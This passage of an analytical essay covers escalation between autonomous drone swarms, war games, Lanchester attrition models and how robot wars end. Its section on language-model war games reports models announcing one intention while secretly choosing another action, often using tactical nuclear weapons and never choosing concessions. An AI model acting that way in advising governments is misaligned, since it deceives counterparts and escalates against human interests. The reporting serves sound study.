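Human decisions are the bottleneck in the first row and nearly so in the second. Fights between swarms at close range therefore push navies towards automation, as missile defence already has. Against a long-range drone, replacing three minutes of human thought with half a second of computation saves less than 2% of the flight time. A government that automated that decision would accept the risk of a false alarm and gain very little time.

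The outcome also depends on what the software responds to. The two ships launched all their drones in seconds because they responded to launches. If they had waited for a hit, the glint would not have set off an exchange, since no drone was coming. But a ship that waits for a hit may lose its drones on the deck, and that same risk gives each side a reason to strike first.

Slow weapons leave one more chance to stop an attack after launch. In the example, 46 seconds pass between the last launch and the first hit, and the captains could use that time to call the drones back. They would need a radio link that still worked, and each would have to trust the other to recall theirs too, because a captain who recalled alone would face 100 drones.

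Political leaders decide more slowly than a captain does. Burgess Laird warns in a RAND commentary that once fighting outpaces their decisions, leaders lose the time to exchange messages and look for a way out. Laird argues that deciding faster than an enemy is an advantage against a state like Iraq or Serbia but dangerous against one with nuclear weapons. If one side holds back to open talks, software written to exploit every tactical opportunity might misread this restraint and attack harder. It might also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to strike.

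Faster machines can also help. Horowitz points out that detecting an attack sooner could give leaders more time to think, and hurried people tend to rely on snap judgements. But leaders benefit only if they use that time to think, which they can't do if the software responds automatically.

### War games with human players

Nobody has publicly reported a battle between the autonomous swarms of two rival states, so most of the evidence comes from war games. The best-known is in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its lead author, Yuna Wong, described the set-up in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game was set in a future Asia where China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had autonomous weapons. The designers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would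 lead to escalation at machine speed.

In this game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended and could not manage. The game escalated to human casualties, and Wong said the first deaths "really raised the temperature". Wong's team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much.

A single exploratory game cannot show how likely any of this is. A table-top exercise also contains no real autonomous weapons, so people must decide how the imaginary ones behave, and a designer who expects machines to escalate may write rules that make them do so. The players' own choices are better evidence than the behavior of the imaginary weapons. Players gave their weapons more autonomy to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. Survey research by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz,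 discussed in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), similarly found that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control. But the signal works only if the rival knows how much autonomy the weapons have, which is not visible from outside, so a state might take on the extra danger without intimidating its rival.

RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that allies may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment. The second finding is more hopeful than Leys's Korean scenario, in which South Korea loses some trust in America because of robotic sentries.

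Erik Lin-Greenberg, an American political scientist, ran wargames designed more like experiments. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), groups of national security professionals faced the same crisis but were randomly assigned either drones or crewed aircraft. Groups with drones were more willing to send them on missions. When the enemy shot one down, they were less inclined to escalate than groups that had lost a crewed aircraft. Random assignment makes it much easier to attribute the difference to the missing crew.

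A real crisis in June 2019 followed the same pattern. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved air strikes, then called them off. He said the strikes would have killed about 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The games and this case both support Leys's view that losing a machine provokes less escalation than losing a pilot. However, the drones were under human control, and people had hours to choose restraint, a choice that an automatic rule for returning fire would have removed.

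### Games played by language models

Since 2024 researchers have also had language models play the leaders in role-playing games. These experiments concern systems that might advise a government. They provide little direct evidence about the software that steers swarms, which is usually much smaller, runs on the drone itself and matches sensor readings to actions without writing out any reasoning. A language model can help write that software, as the group in Russia wanted Claude to do, but its tendency to escalate in a game does not automatically carry over to the code.

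The early results were alarming. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run invented nations and found that most of them escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some built up arms against each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts playing the same game about the United States and China. The models in both studies are now old.

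Payne tested newer models in 21 games between two nuclear-armed superpowers, 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to imitate an accident or a disobedient officer. It showed the opponent the action without indicating that it was unintended.

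| Share of games in which the model reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model took a player's role only 14 times, so Gemini's 7% is one game and GPT-5.2's 14% is two. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the model chose a lower level and a simulated accident raised it to all-out war. In one of them, it had ordered tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets". When a player is already near the top of the scale, a smaller accidental escalation is enough to reach it.

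No model in the tournament chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Models that were losing sometimes reduced their violence, but the mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than the other models'. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of the six games with no fixed end and in all eight games with a known final turn. This may be evidence that time pressure causes escalation, but the models had as long to reason on the last turn as on the first. The pressure came from the fact that a losing player would soon have no further chance to recover, which resembles the motive for preventive war more than a flash war. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

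In a much larger test, however, models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, between 8% and 23% of a model's answers involved nuclear weapons, but nearly all of those were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to choose no escalation, at 58%.

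The two sets of figures are closer than they look, because a game gives a player many chances to escalate. If a model had a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, and the turns were independent, it would use them at least once in about 26% of 16-turn games. Payne's models also faced an opponent that was escalating, and they had a contest to win.

The models were also inconsistent. When only the order of the options changed, all five answers agreed on just 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues mention another experiment, by Touchent, in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A government that consulted such a model once would not know whether the answer was typical or due to chance. Jensen and colleagues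 used fixed options and single decisions, and they do not claim to show how a model would behave inside a real staff. They also did not measure time, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model's advice would make a crisis move faster.

### Whether armies can move at machine speed

Jon Lindsay, an American political scientist, doubts that war will speed up as much as the flash-war argument assumes. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Companies can often supply both, because they have millions of past transactions and agree on what counts as success. But wars are rare, each differs from the last, and the enemy tries to make past data useless. The people in charge also often disagree about what they are trying to achieve. If AI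 did make war change faster, it would work less well, because a model trained on last month's fighting would be out of date.

Lindsay draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the "Star Wars" missile shield. Parnas argued that nobody could test the shield's software under realistic conditions before the one war in which it had to work. Military software normally becomes reliable because people repair it in the field, and Parnas recalled programmers' notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

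This is a strong objection to the idea of whole armies fighting at machine speed, but a weaker one to the case of the two ships. Lindsay accepts that automation works where the problem is narrow and stable, and shooting at whatever flies towards a ship is close to that kind of problem. Parnas's argument can even make a flash war seem more likely if states field the software anyway, because code that nobody can test realistically is more prone to misclassify a glint as a launch.

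States might field fast autonomous weapons because their rivals do. On 80,000 Hours, Scharre quoted Robert Work's question about what America should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. A simple duel shows why the question is hard. Suppose a fast machine hits half the time and a slower one, with a person checking each shot, hits 80% of the time. They take turns, and the fast machine shoots first. It wins with its first shot 50% of the time, and 10% of the time both miss and the duel starts again. The fast machine therefore wins 56% of duels despite being much less accurate. If the slower machine shot first, it would win 89%.

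The duel leaves out fights that start because of a bad decision. Suppose a navy's software checks 500 objects a day and mistakes one in 100,000 for an attack. With automatic fire, it starts a fight by mistake about every 200 days. If a person catches 95% of the errors, that happens about every eleven years. In peacetime, having a person check is clearly worth the delay. Once a war is under way, another false alarm does less harm and a slow response is more dangerous. A navy therefore has good reason to hand control to the software somewhere between peace and war. It is likely to do so in a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous.

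Scharre thinks the outcome is still open. He expects that it will be several decades before machine-speed combat could spread along a whole front, and says that armies can choose how to use the technology. He would keep people in control of escalation in particular, because a soldier can follow an order such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war", while software may not grasp what the order implies.

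Armies with a few fast weapons and slow command seem more likely than armies that are fast at every level. Ukraine and Russia have automated parts of a drone's flight, but their headquarters still take hours or days to make larger decisions. Slow command makes it less likely that a whole war will be fought at machine speed. It does not prevent a machine-speed skirmish at the start, which headquarters will learn about only afterwards.

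### Brakes on automated escalation

The most direct way to curb escalation is to limit what software may attack without human permission. A navy could let it shoot down incoming drones but not attack the ship that sent them. In the example, the first ship would then have fired interceptors at an empty patch of sea. The second ship would have had no attack to respond to, provided its software could distinguish an interceptor from an attack drone.

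A state can benefit from such a limit even if its rival refuses to copy it. If one ship sends two drones for each launch it detects but the other sends only four for every ten, the product of the two ratios is 0.8 and the exchange dies out. But in a real attack, the restrained ship would meet 100 drones with only 40. Its captain would probably keep to the limit on a quiet patrol and be tempted to drop it when an attack seemed likely, and the other side could not see the change.

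Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement among the leading military powers to restrict or forbid encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms. They thought no state with such weapons would accept the agreement, because it would mean giving up too much military capability.

Keeping the machines apart gives people more time to decide. Three minutes' warning requires 7.2 km of separation against the drones in the example and 54 km against a missile flying at 300 metres a second. Radar can measure distance, so a minimum distance is easier to check than a software setting. But it helps only if the software also waits. Ships 54 km apart that could detect each other's launches and replied at once would still launch everything on their decks in four seconds. Navies also quarrel over distance in disputed waters, where staying away can look like giving up a claim. When the United States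 and the Soviet Union negotiated their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused.

Hotlines are too slow to interrupt the first exchange of fire, but they could prevent a second. If two captains have contradictory records of what happened, somebody needs to compare those records before their governments retaliate. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link for this sort of emergency after the Cuban missile crisis. But a hotline works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart on the day an American fighter shot down an uncrewed Chinese balloon.

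Horowitz proposes an information-sharing agreement for autonomous incidents. It would set up the contacts in advance, which might make it easier to believe a rival who blames an attack on a software fault. Horowitz judges that the 1972 agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, and expects a new one to work best in peacetime. Governments may also withhold information that would help a rival improve its weapons.

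American policy has so far put much more effort into building autonomous weapons than into restraining them. According to the Arms Control Association, a US commission on AI endorsed well-tested autonomous weapons but warned that their unchecked spread could cause "unintended conflict escalation". Four of the 756 pages in the commission's report covered ways to reduce that danger.

States are most likely to keep the measures that serve them even if the other side cheats. A navy that stops its own software from attacking ships without permission avoids starting a war by mistake, whatever its rival does. Telling a rival where the machines are patrolling is harder to sustain, because the rival could use that information to target them in a crisis.

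## How long a battle between robot forces lasts

The length of a battle between two robot forces depends on attrition, the wearing down of a force by losses. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, worked out the basic equations for attrition in 1914, in an article on the principle of concentration for the journal *Engineering*. M. Osipov, a Russian, reached similar equations independently a year later. Many of the US Army's combat simulations still used modified versions of Lanchester's equations in 2017.

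### The square law

Let A and B be the numbers of machines on the two sides. Each machine on side A destroys a enemy machines an hour, and each on side B destroys b. These letters are killing rates here, not the drag in Richardson's equations. If every machine can see the enemy, aims its fire and moves to a new target once it has destroyed the last one, then

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA.

Each side's hourly losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves dA/dB = bB/aA, or aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides gives

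aA² − bB² = constant.

The left-hand side stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, side B runs out of machines first, and if it is negative, side A does. A force's strength is therefore the effectiveness of each machine multiplied by the square of the number of machines. The number is squared because a force that is twice as large fires twice as many shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over twice as many targets. A force outnumbered three to one needs machines that are nine times as effective to match its enemy.

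### Three hundred aircraft against 950 drones

Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND applied this law to AI in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). According to ScienceBlog's article on the report, *The Next War Will Be Won*, they draw on a case from 1945. Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, but by the square law three times as many Mustangs were enough to cancel that advantage. The RAND team thinks a ninefold advantage in lethality is probably about the most any side can achieve against a capable rival.

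In a hypothetical ScienceBlog example, 300 advanced autonomous aircraft fight 950 cheaper drones, and each aircraft is nine times as effective as a drone. The aircraft have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500. The drones win with about 304 left, which is the square root of the difference.

To find how long this takes, the equations have to be solved with time put back in. Let q be the square root of the weaker side's strength divided by the stronger side's, here 900/950. The battle lasts

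T = ln[(1 + q)/(1 − q)] / (2√(ab)).

Suppose each drone downs 0.1 aircraft an hour, so each aircraft downs 0.9 drones an hour. Then √(ab) is 0.3, (1 + q)/(1 − q) is 37, and the battle lasts about six hours. After one hour, 217 aircraft and 719 drones are left, and after three hours, 105 aircraft and 438 drones are left. Few human commanders would keep fighting until they had lost every machine. If the aircraft withdrew after losing 30%, the battle would end in a little more than an hour.

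If both sides fire ten times faster, the same battle takes 36 minutes. The drones still win with 304 survivors, because a and b both increase tenfold and their ratio stays the same. Changing the number of drones has a much larger effect.

| Drones at the start | Winner | Winner's machines left | Length in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Aircraft | 137 | 4.7 |
| 900 | Neither | None | No fixed end |
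| 950 | Drones | 304 | 6.0 |
| 1,200 | Drones | 794 | 3.2 |
| 1,800 | Drones | 1,559 | 1.8 |

With 900 drones, both forces halve every 2.3 hours. With 950, less than 6% more, a third of the swarm survives. Such a battle is unstable at any speed because the slightly stronger side gets further ahead as the fighting goes on, and lopsided battles are also the shortest.

If each hit is random and the average rates stay the same, the aircraft win a little under one battle in ten. ScienceBlog's statement that the swarm wins "every time" is true of the equations, which leave out chance.

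### The price of numbers

The winning side in this example loses 646 drones to destroy 300 aircraft, so it needs cheap drones. RAND estimates, according to ScienceBlog, that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, the 950 drones would cost about two thirds as much as the 300 aircraft, and the 646 lost drones would cost less than half as much as the aircraft they destroyed. This comparison favors the drones, because it uses the price of a crewed aircraft, while the 300 aircraft in ScienceBlog's example are also uncrewed.

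According to the RAND team, a side that relied on numbers used to spend more in total than one that relied on quality, but AI could let it spend less. Robotic aircraft need no ejection seats, life support or pilot training, and an air force could store them for years like missiles, testing a few now and then. Cheap weapons have also become accurate. Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for large numbers of weapons with the sort of precision that only expensive cruise missiles used to offer.

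Some of the robots on order are not very cheap, though. CSIS's *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat* cites an official estimate of $25 million to $30 million for one of the US Air Force's planned autonomous combat aircraft. The original estimate for a next-generation crewed fighter was about ten times as much, so by the square law the fighter would have to be 100 times as effective to be worth the money. But 950 of the robots would still cost at least $24 billion, and a government might hesitate to lose two thirds of them in an afternoon. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND report warns the Pentagon against fitting every robot with the best equipment available, and says it must accept losing some.

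### Resupply and long campaigns

Few replacements can reach a battle that lasts six hours. Over a campaign of several months, both sides keep receiving new machines, and both lose some to crashes, breakdowns and flat batteries as well as to the enemy. Suppose side A receives r machines a day and loses a fraction m of its own force to such causes, while side B receives s and loses a fraction n. With all rates now per day,

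dA/dt = r − mA − bB

dB/dt = s − nB − aA.

A stalemate is possible where deliveries exactly replace losses on both sides, at A = (nr − bs)/(mn − ab) and B = (ms − ar)/(mn − ab), provided both numbers are positive. Whether it lasts depends on the same kind of test as in Richardson's arms races. One extra machine on side A eventually leaves B's force a/n smaller, and each missing B machine lets A's force grow by b/m, so the lead fades if (a/n) × (b/m) is less than one. The stalemate is therefore stable only if

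mn > ab.

If ab is larger, a small lead grows until one side collapses. In the table's three examples, each side receives 150 machines a day and one side starts about 2% ahead.

| Share of own force lost to wear each day | Enemy machines each one destroys a day | Size of each force at the stalemate | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 1,000 | Halves every 14 days |
| 5% | 0.10 | 1,000 | Doubles every 14 days, and the weaker side collapses after three months |
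| 10% | 0.50 | 250 | Doubles every 1.7 days, and the weaker side collapses within 12 days |

In the second row, the two sides have identical machines and factories, but one starts with 1,010 machines and the other with 990. This difference is enough to decide the campaign. After the collapse, the winner destroys the loser's new machines as fast as they arrive.

The third row differs from the first only in that the weapons kill ten times faster. Faster fire only shortened the six-hour battle, because that battle involved no wear or deliveries. In a campaign, wear and deliveries continue at the same rate, so faster fire can make an otherwise lasting stalemate collapse.

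Factory output matters even in a stable stalemate. If one side in the first row receives 180 machines a day instead of 150, the forces settle at 1,400 and 800, so 20% more production leads to a force 75% larger than the other side's. A side that loses a six-hour battle can also fight again if its factories replace what it lost, as Ukraine's factories could quickly do for small drones.

Many drones are one-way weapons, destroyed in their own attacks. In the equations, the "wear" on such drones is mainly the share of the stock launched each day. The killing rate is then that share multiplied by the number of enemy machines destroyed per launch. The condition for stability, that mn is greater than ab, is then met whenever the two sides' kills per launch multiply to less than one. If both sides use interceptors that hit half the time, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the contest would last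 a long time. A drone that burns a depot full of other drones raises the product well above one. Kills per launch also decided whether a missile force gained by striking first, so attacks on depots make both a crisis and a campaign less stable. Ukraine's long stalemate is consistent with this arithmetic, but many drones there attack people and vehicles, which the equations leave out.

### Waves, jamming and dispersal

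The square law assumes that the whole force fights at once. If the 950 drones arrive in two waves of 475, the aircraft beat each wave in turn and finish with about 200 left. Lanchester made this point about concentrating forces, which is hard in practice for a large swarm because it needs somewhere to launch from and room to fly.

Jamming that halved the effectiveness of all 950 drones would have the same result as splitting them into two waves. Losing just over 10% of their effectiveness would reverse the outcome. Autonomous drones have no link to a pilot for the enemy to jam. But Horowitz told ChinaTalk that armies might not want them to communicate with one another either, because an enemy could jam or hack those signals. Drones that cannot communicate may waste attacks on the same targets. If 100 drones each choose at random among 100 targets and never miss, they hit only about 63 of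 the targets.

The law also assumes that everyone is within range. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, dropped this assumption and simulated one swarm flying at a valuable target while another tried to intercept it. Each drone shot at its nearest enemy, and its chance of a kill fell with distance. As in Lanchester's equations, the ratio of the two sides' rates of fire mattered, but raising both together made almost no difference.

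Quality mattered somewhat more than it does under the square law. The number of defenders needed to break even rose with the ratio of the rates of fire to the power of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 in the square law. Each attacker that fired nine times as fast as a defender was therefore worth about 3.7 defenders instead of three. At that rate, 300 advanced aircraft would match about 1,120 drones, so the 950 drones would lose.

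Tactics and range also had large effects. In one run with 40 identical drones on each side, the attackers dodged around the defenders, destroyed all of them and then hit the target. By the fitted formula, stopping 50 attackers takes about 83 defenders with the same weapons, or 99 that fire twice as fast but have only two thirds of the range. If the defenders' range was too short, the attacking swarm became as dangerous as one 10 to 100 times its size. These results come from one simulated set-up, which Clark and colleagues did not test against real drones, but they still make it hard to trust any forecast that depends on the difference between 900 drones and 950.

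When forces scatter, a battle can break up into separate duels, for which Lanchester had a different law. ScienceBlog describes the advanced aircraft as destroying nine enemies for each one lost. They manage only about 2.2 in the massed battle, because the drones outnumber them, but they could reach nine in a series of duels. The 950 drones would then down about 106 aircraft, leaving 194, so the aircraft would win the scattered battle despite losing the massed one. Scattered battles also tend to end slowly, because the last machines are the hardest to find. If it takes an hour to find one drone when 100 are hiding, it may take ten hours when ten are left.

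### Layered defences

Several layers of interceptors, guns and jammers may protect a ship or city. They stop a certain number of weapons, so a small attack does no damage and a slightly larger one can do a great deal. Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a model of this in 1995 for missile battles between ships.

Suppose two fleets of robot boats meet, and each boat can fire four missiles at once, shoot down three and survive one hit but not two. If each fleet has ten boats, each faces 40 missiles, shoots down 30 and loses five boats to the other ten. If one fleet has twelve boats, it fires 48 missiles, and the 18 that get through sink nine of the enemy's ten boats. The smaller fleet fires 40 missiles, but only four get through, sinking two boats. A 20% advantage in numbers therefore leaves ten boats against one within the few minutes the missiles take to arrive.

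If every boat could shoot down five missiles instead of three, neither fleet would lose anything, and the battle would go on until one of them ran short of interceptors. Good defences can therefore lead to a long stalemate, or to a sudden defeat once an attack is large enough to saturate them. Lanchester's equations don't capture either outcome because they assume that losses accumulate smoothly from the first minute.

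### Hiding from machines

Burdette and his colleagues recommend that the United States look for ways to use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". (Mission command means senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them.) Deception affects how long a battle lasts because the square law applies only to targets the enemy has found.

According to ScienceBlog's account of the report, the RAND team expects AI to make concealment more systematic. A "fog of war machine" would be software that manages a whole army's deception by coordinating decoys, sending fake radio traffic and moving troops when no satellite is overhead. It might also reveal some real forces if that would confuse the enemy more. The aim is to give the enemy too many possible targets to sort through, and the team doubts that better sensors and faster analysis would clear up the confusion.

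Part of the report's argument is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve the problem quickly in every case. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because good approximate answers are often available and may be all an army needs. The report's other, stronger reason is that no computer can analyse information its sensors never collected.

*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how Chinese troops are already learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed junk data to an enemy's software. Generative AI can also produce false radar, sound and heat signatures, according to Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI Induced Fog of War* (2026).

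Suppose 950 decoys fly with the 950 drones in the example, and the aircraft waste half their shots because they cannot tell drones from decoys. The drones then win in under four hours, with about 705 left instead of 304. If the aircraft have equally good decoys, both sides waste half their shots. The drones still win with 304 left, as they did without decoys, but the battle takes twelve hours. Good concealment on both sides therefore lengthens a battle, just as faster fire shortens it.

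The recommendations for mass and deception can also conflict. If both forces hide so well that they meet only in scattered duels, the better machine regains the advantage, and large numbers of cheap machines are less useful.

### Real battles and how armies use their forces

Lanchester's equations have a mixed record against real battles. In 1954 J. H. Engel showed that they could closely reproduce American losses on Iwo Jima, but there were no daily records of Japanese strength to check the equations for the other side. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes used daily figures for both sides and found that none of the basic laws fitted well, and none did consistently better than the others. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes much of the difference between simulations of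 particular battles and what happened in them to chance.

The American political scientist Stephen Biddle raises a more basic objection in *Military Power* (2004), arguing that how armies use their forces matters more than how many troops they have or how advanced their weapons are. Since 1918, well-trained armies have survived modern firepower by dispersing, using cover, suppressing the enemy with their own fire while they move, and keeping reserves well behind the front. Armies that do this badly suffer heavy losses whatever their numbers. Near Caen in July 1944, for example, British armoured divisions with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans attacked a deep, well-hidden defence, lost several hundred tanks and advanced only a few miles. Biddle also found that the usual measures of material strength predicted the winners of wars no better than chance.

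Lanchester's coefficients a and b depend on how exposed each force is, not only on its weapons. Under the square law, an army that cuts its losses tenfold by dispersing and using cover gains as much as it would from having 3.2 times as many troops. Few armies can outnumber a serious rival by that much, but Biddle's cases suggest that differences in skill this large do occur.

Robots might narrow those differences. Soldiers need years of training to move under fire, while an army can copy a good tactic to every machine it owns overnight. But an enemy can study the tactic and adapt to it, which would be easier if the swarm always behaved the same way.

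Biddle's theory is about war on land, where there is plenty of cover. Robots fighting over open water have much less cover, apart from decoys and jamming, so the six-hour battle is a better guide to fights between fleets or air forces than between ground robots. On land, a side that spreads out and hides can make even a much stronger enemy spend weeks looking for it.

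## What ends a war when few soldiers are at risk

A war lasts until both governments would rather stop or one of them can no longer fight. A battle can show in a single day which army is stronger without ending the war. At Sedan in September 1870, six weeks into the Franco-Prussian War, the Germans captured Emperor Napoleon III and about 100,000 of his soldiers. A new French government refused the German terms and raised new armies, and the fighting continued until the end of January 1871.

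AI can shorten battles only so far. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that an exchange of missiles might be over within ten hours, but a ground invasion would still take days at least. Politics can then prolong the war by months or years.

### When fighting leads to a deal

Besides the commitment problem, Fearon's explanation for war was that states are unsure of each other's strength, partly because both sides bluff about it. Fighting then tests their claims.

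Suppose an attacker and a defender dispute a territory worth 1 to each. The attacker thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, the defender puts the attacker's chance at 20%, and fighting to the end would inflict losses worth 0.15 on each side. The attacker will not settle for less than 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 of the territory, and the defender will not give up more than 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. No division satisfies both, so they fight. If the first battles bring both estimates to 50%, both would accept any division that gives the attacker between 0.35 and 0.65.

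Let p be the attacker's estimate of its own chance, q the defender's estimate of the same chance, and c and d the two sides' costs. A deal is possible once

p − q ≤ c + d.

Fighting can lead to a deal by narrowing the gap between the two governments' estimates of how the war will end, as both see how it is going. Expected losses can also rise until the remaining disagreement is no longer worth fighting over. A war can end without a deal if one side takes everything it wants and the other cannot resist. Gartzke notes in the essay *Blood and robots* (2019) that few wars end this way, because the losing side usually sees what is coming and settles first.

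### Two opposite predictions

Robots could shorten a war by showing sooner which side is stronger. Suppose each side believes its own swarm would win four battles out of five. If the attacker then wins three in a row, that result is 64 times as likely if the attacker is right as if the defender is (0.8³ compared with 0.2³). A defender that had been 95% sure of its own view should now think the attacker's view is 77% likely to be right. If each battle takes six hours, this could happen within a few days.

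This works only if the results of earlier battles still apply. A defender whose engineers rewrite the software after each defeat has some reason to expect the next battle to go differently. Robots may also increase the initial disagreement, since software is hard to judge from outside.

Considering what each side loses by fighting leads to the opposite prediction. If machines replace soldiers, those losses shrink, and the two estimates have to be closer together before either side would rather settle. In the next table, the gap between the estimates starts at 0.6, as in the example, and halves at regular intervals.

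| | Soldiers | Robots, same pace of learning | Robots, twice the pace | Robots, four times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined cost of fighting on | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Time for the gap to halve | 2 months | 2 months | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| Length of the war | 2 months | 5.2 months | 2.6 months | 1.3 months |

With these figures, robots shorten the war only if they reveal the likely outcome more than about 2.6 times as quickly as soldiers would.

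Gartzke doubts that faster learning would be enough, because a war's outcome depends on resolve as well as military strength. Resolve here means how much each government is prepared to sacrifice. A battle between machines shows which force is better but gives little evidence of resolve. Gartzke contrasts this with a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, in which two planets fight by computer simulation and then kill as many of their own citizens as the computer counts as dead. That war would show how much each planet could bear, but not which had the better weapons.

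In the example, suppose 0.2 of the initial gap comes from disagreement about which side would give up first, and robot battles do not reduce that disagreement. The gap can then never fall below 0.2. With combined costs of 0.1, no deal is possible, however quickly the battles reveal which force is stronger.

Real robot battles would reveal slightly more, because losing anything valuable shows some resolve, as Gartzke accepts. But armies buy robots largely because losing them hurts less, so a government that loses 10,000 drones shows only that it was willing to lose drones.

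### Why people may still have to suffer

Scharre reaches a similar conclusion from the war in Ukraine. On paper, he says, Russia should have won within 30 days, and he and many other analysts expected it to. They could count the tanks, but Ukrainian morale, leadership and will to fight were much harder to measure. He describes what followed as largely a contest over which side would endure more suffering for longer. He therefore does not expect robots to make war bloodless, because politically "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end".

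The arithmetic is simple if a government has a limit to the losses it will accept. Suppose it would give up after 20,000 of its soldiers had died. At 200 deaths a day, it reaches that limit in 100 days. If robots take over enough of the fighting to cut deaths to 20 a day, it takes 1,000 days. Money would also run out eventually, but a state that lost 1,000 drones a day at $30,000 each would spend about $11 billion a year, which a large country could afford for a long time. (No government has so exact a limit, and many raise it as the war goes on, to avoid admitting that earlier deaths were for nothing.)

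Robots are also unlikely to keep soldiers out of danger. Gartzke and Scharre both mention Richard Gatling, who hoped his rapid-firing gun would save lives by letting armies send fewer men into battle. Its successors, the machine guns of the First World War, helped kill millions. Scharre expects armies to keep people near the front to direct their robots, because short-range radio links are easier to protect from jamming than long-range ones.

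### Civilians and industry as targets

An army that cannot hurt its enemy on the battlefield has a reason to attack elsewhere. In one kind of war Gartzke considers, one side has robots and the other has only soldiers. Destroying the robots achieves little, since the side that has them is richer and will replace them. But that side may have chosen to fight only because it expected few casualties, so a modest number of deaths could make it leave. In 1993 the deaths of 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu led President Clinton to withdraw from Somalia. When no soldiers are within reach, Gartzke expects the weaker side to attack the other's leaders, supply lines, allies and, in the end, its population.

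In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues also think states without autonomous weapons may turn to terrorism and assassination, because they can no longer deter an invader by killing its troops.

In Gartzke's other case, both sides have robots and one side's robots win. The loser can refuse to accept defeat and build more. The winner then has to offer generous terms or attack something else, most obviously the factories that build the robots. If robots also staff the factories, destroying them need not kill anyone. But a government that has lost its army and its factories can still refuse to surrender. Gartzke thinks the winner will then be tempted to attack people.

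The 1991 Gulf War illustrates the first part of this. More than five weeks of bombing, with few losses to the attackers, did not persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait. The ground attack that drove his army out took about 100 hours, as Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, recalls. ("RMA" stands for "revolution in military affairs", a 1990s term for the effect of precision weapons and computers on war.)

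Kuwait also suggests a limit to Gartzke's argument. He distinguishes coercion, which requires the loser's consent, from conquest, which does not. He expects automation to benefit ground forces most and thinks it may reverse the decline of wars over territory. If the winner's surviving robots can occupy the disputed place, the loser's refusal to concede matters much less. A war over an uninhabited island could therefore end soon after the battle for it. A war over who governs a country is harder to finish this way, since the robots would have to control millions of people who may resist.

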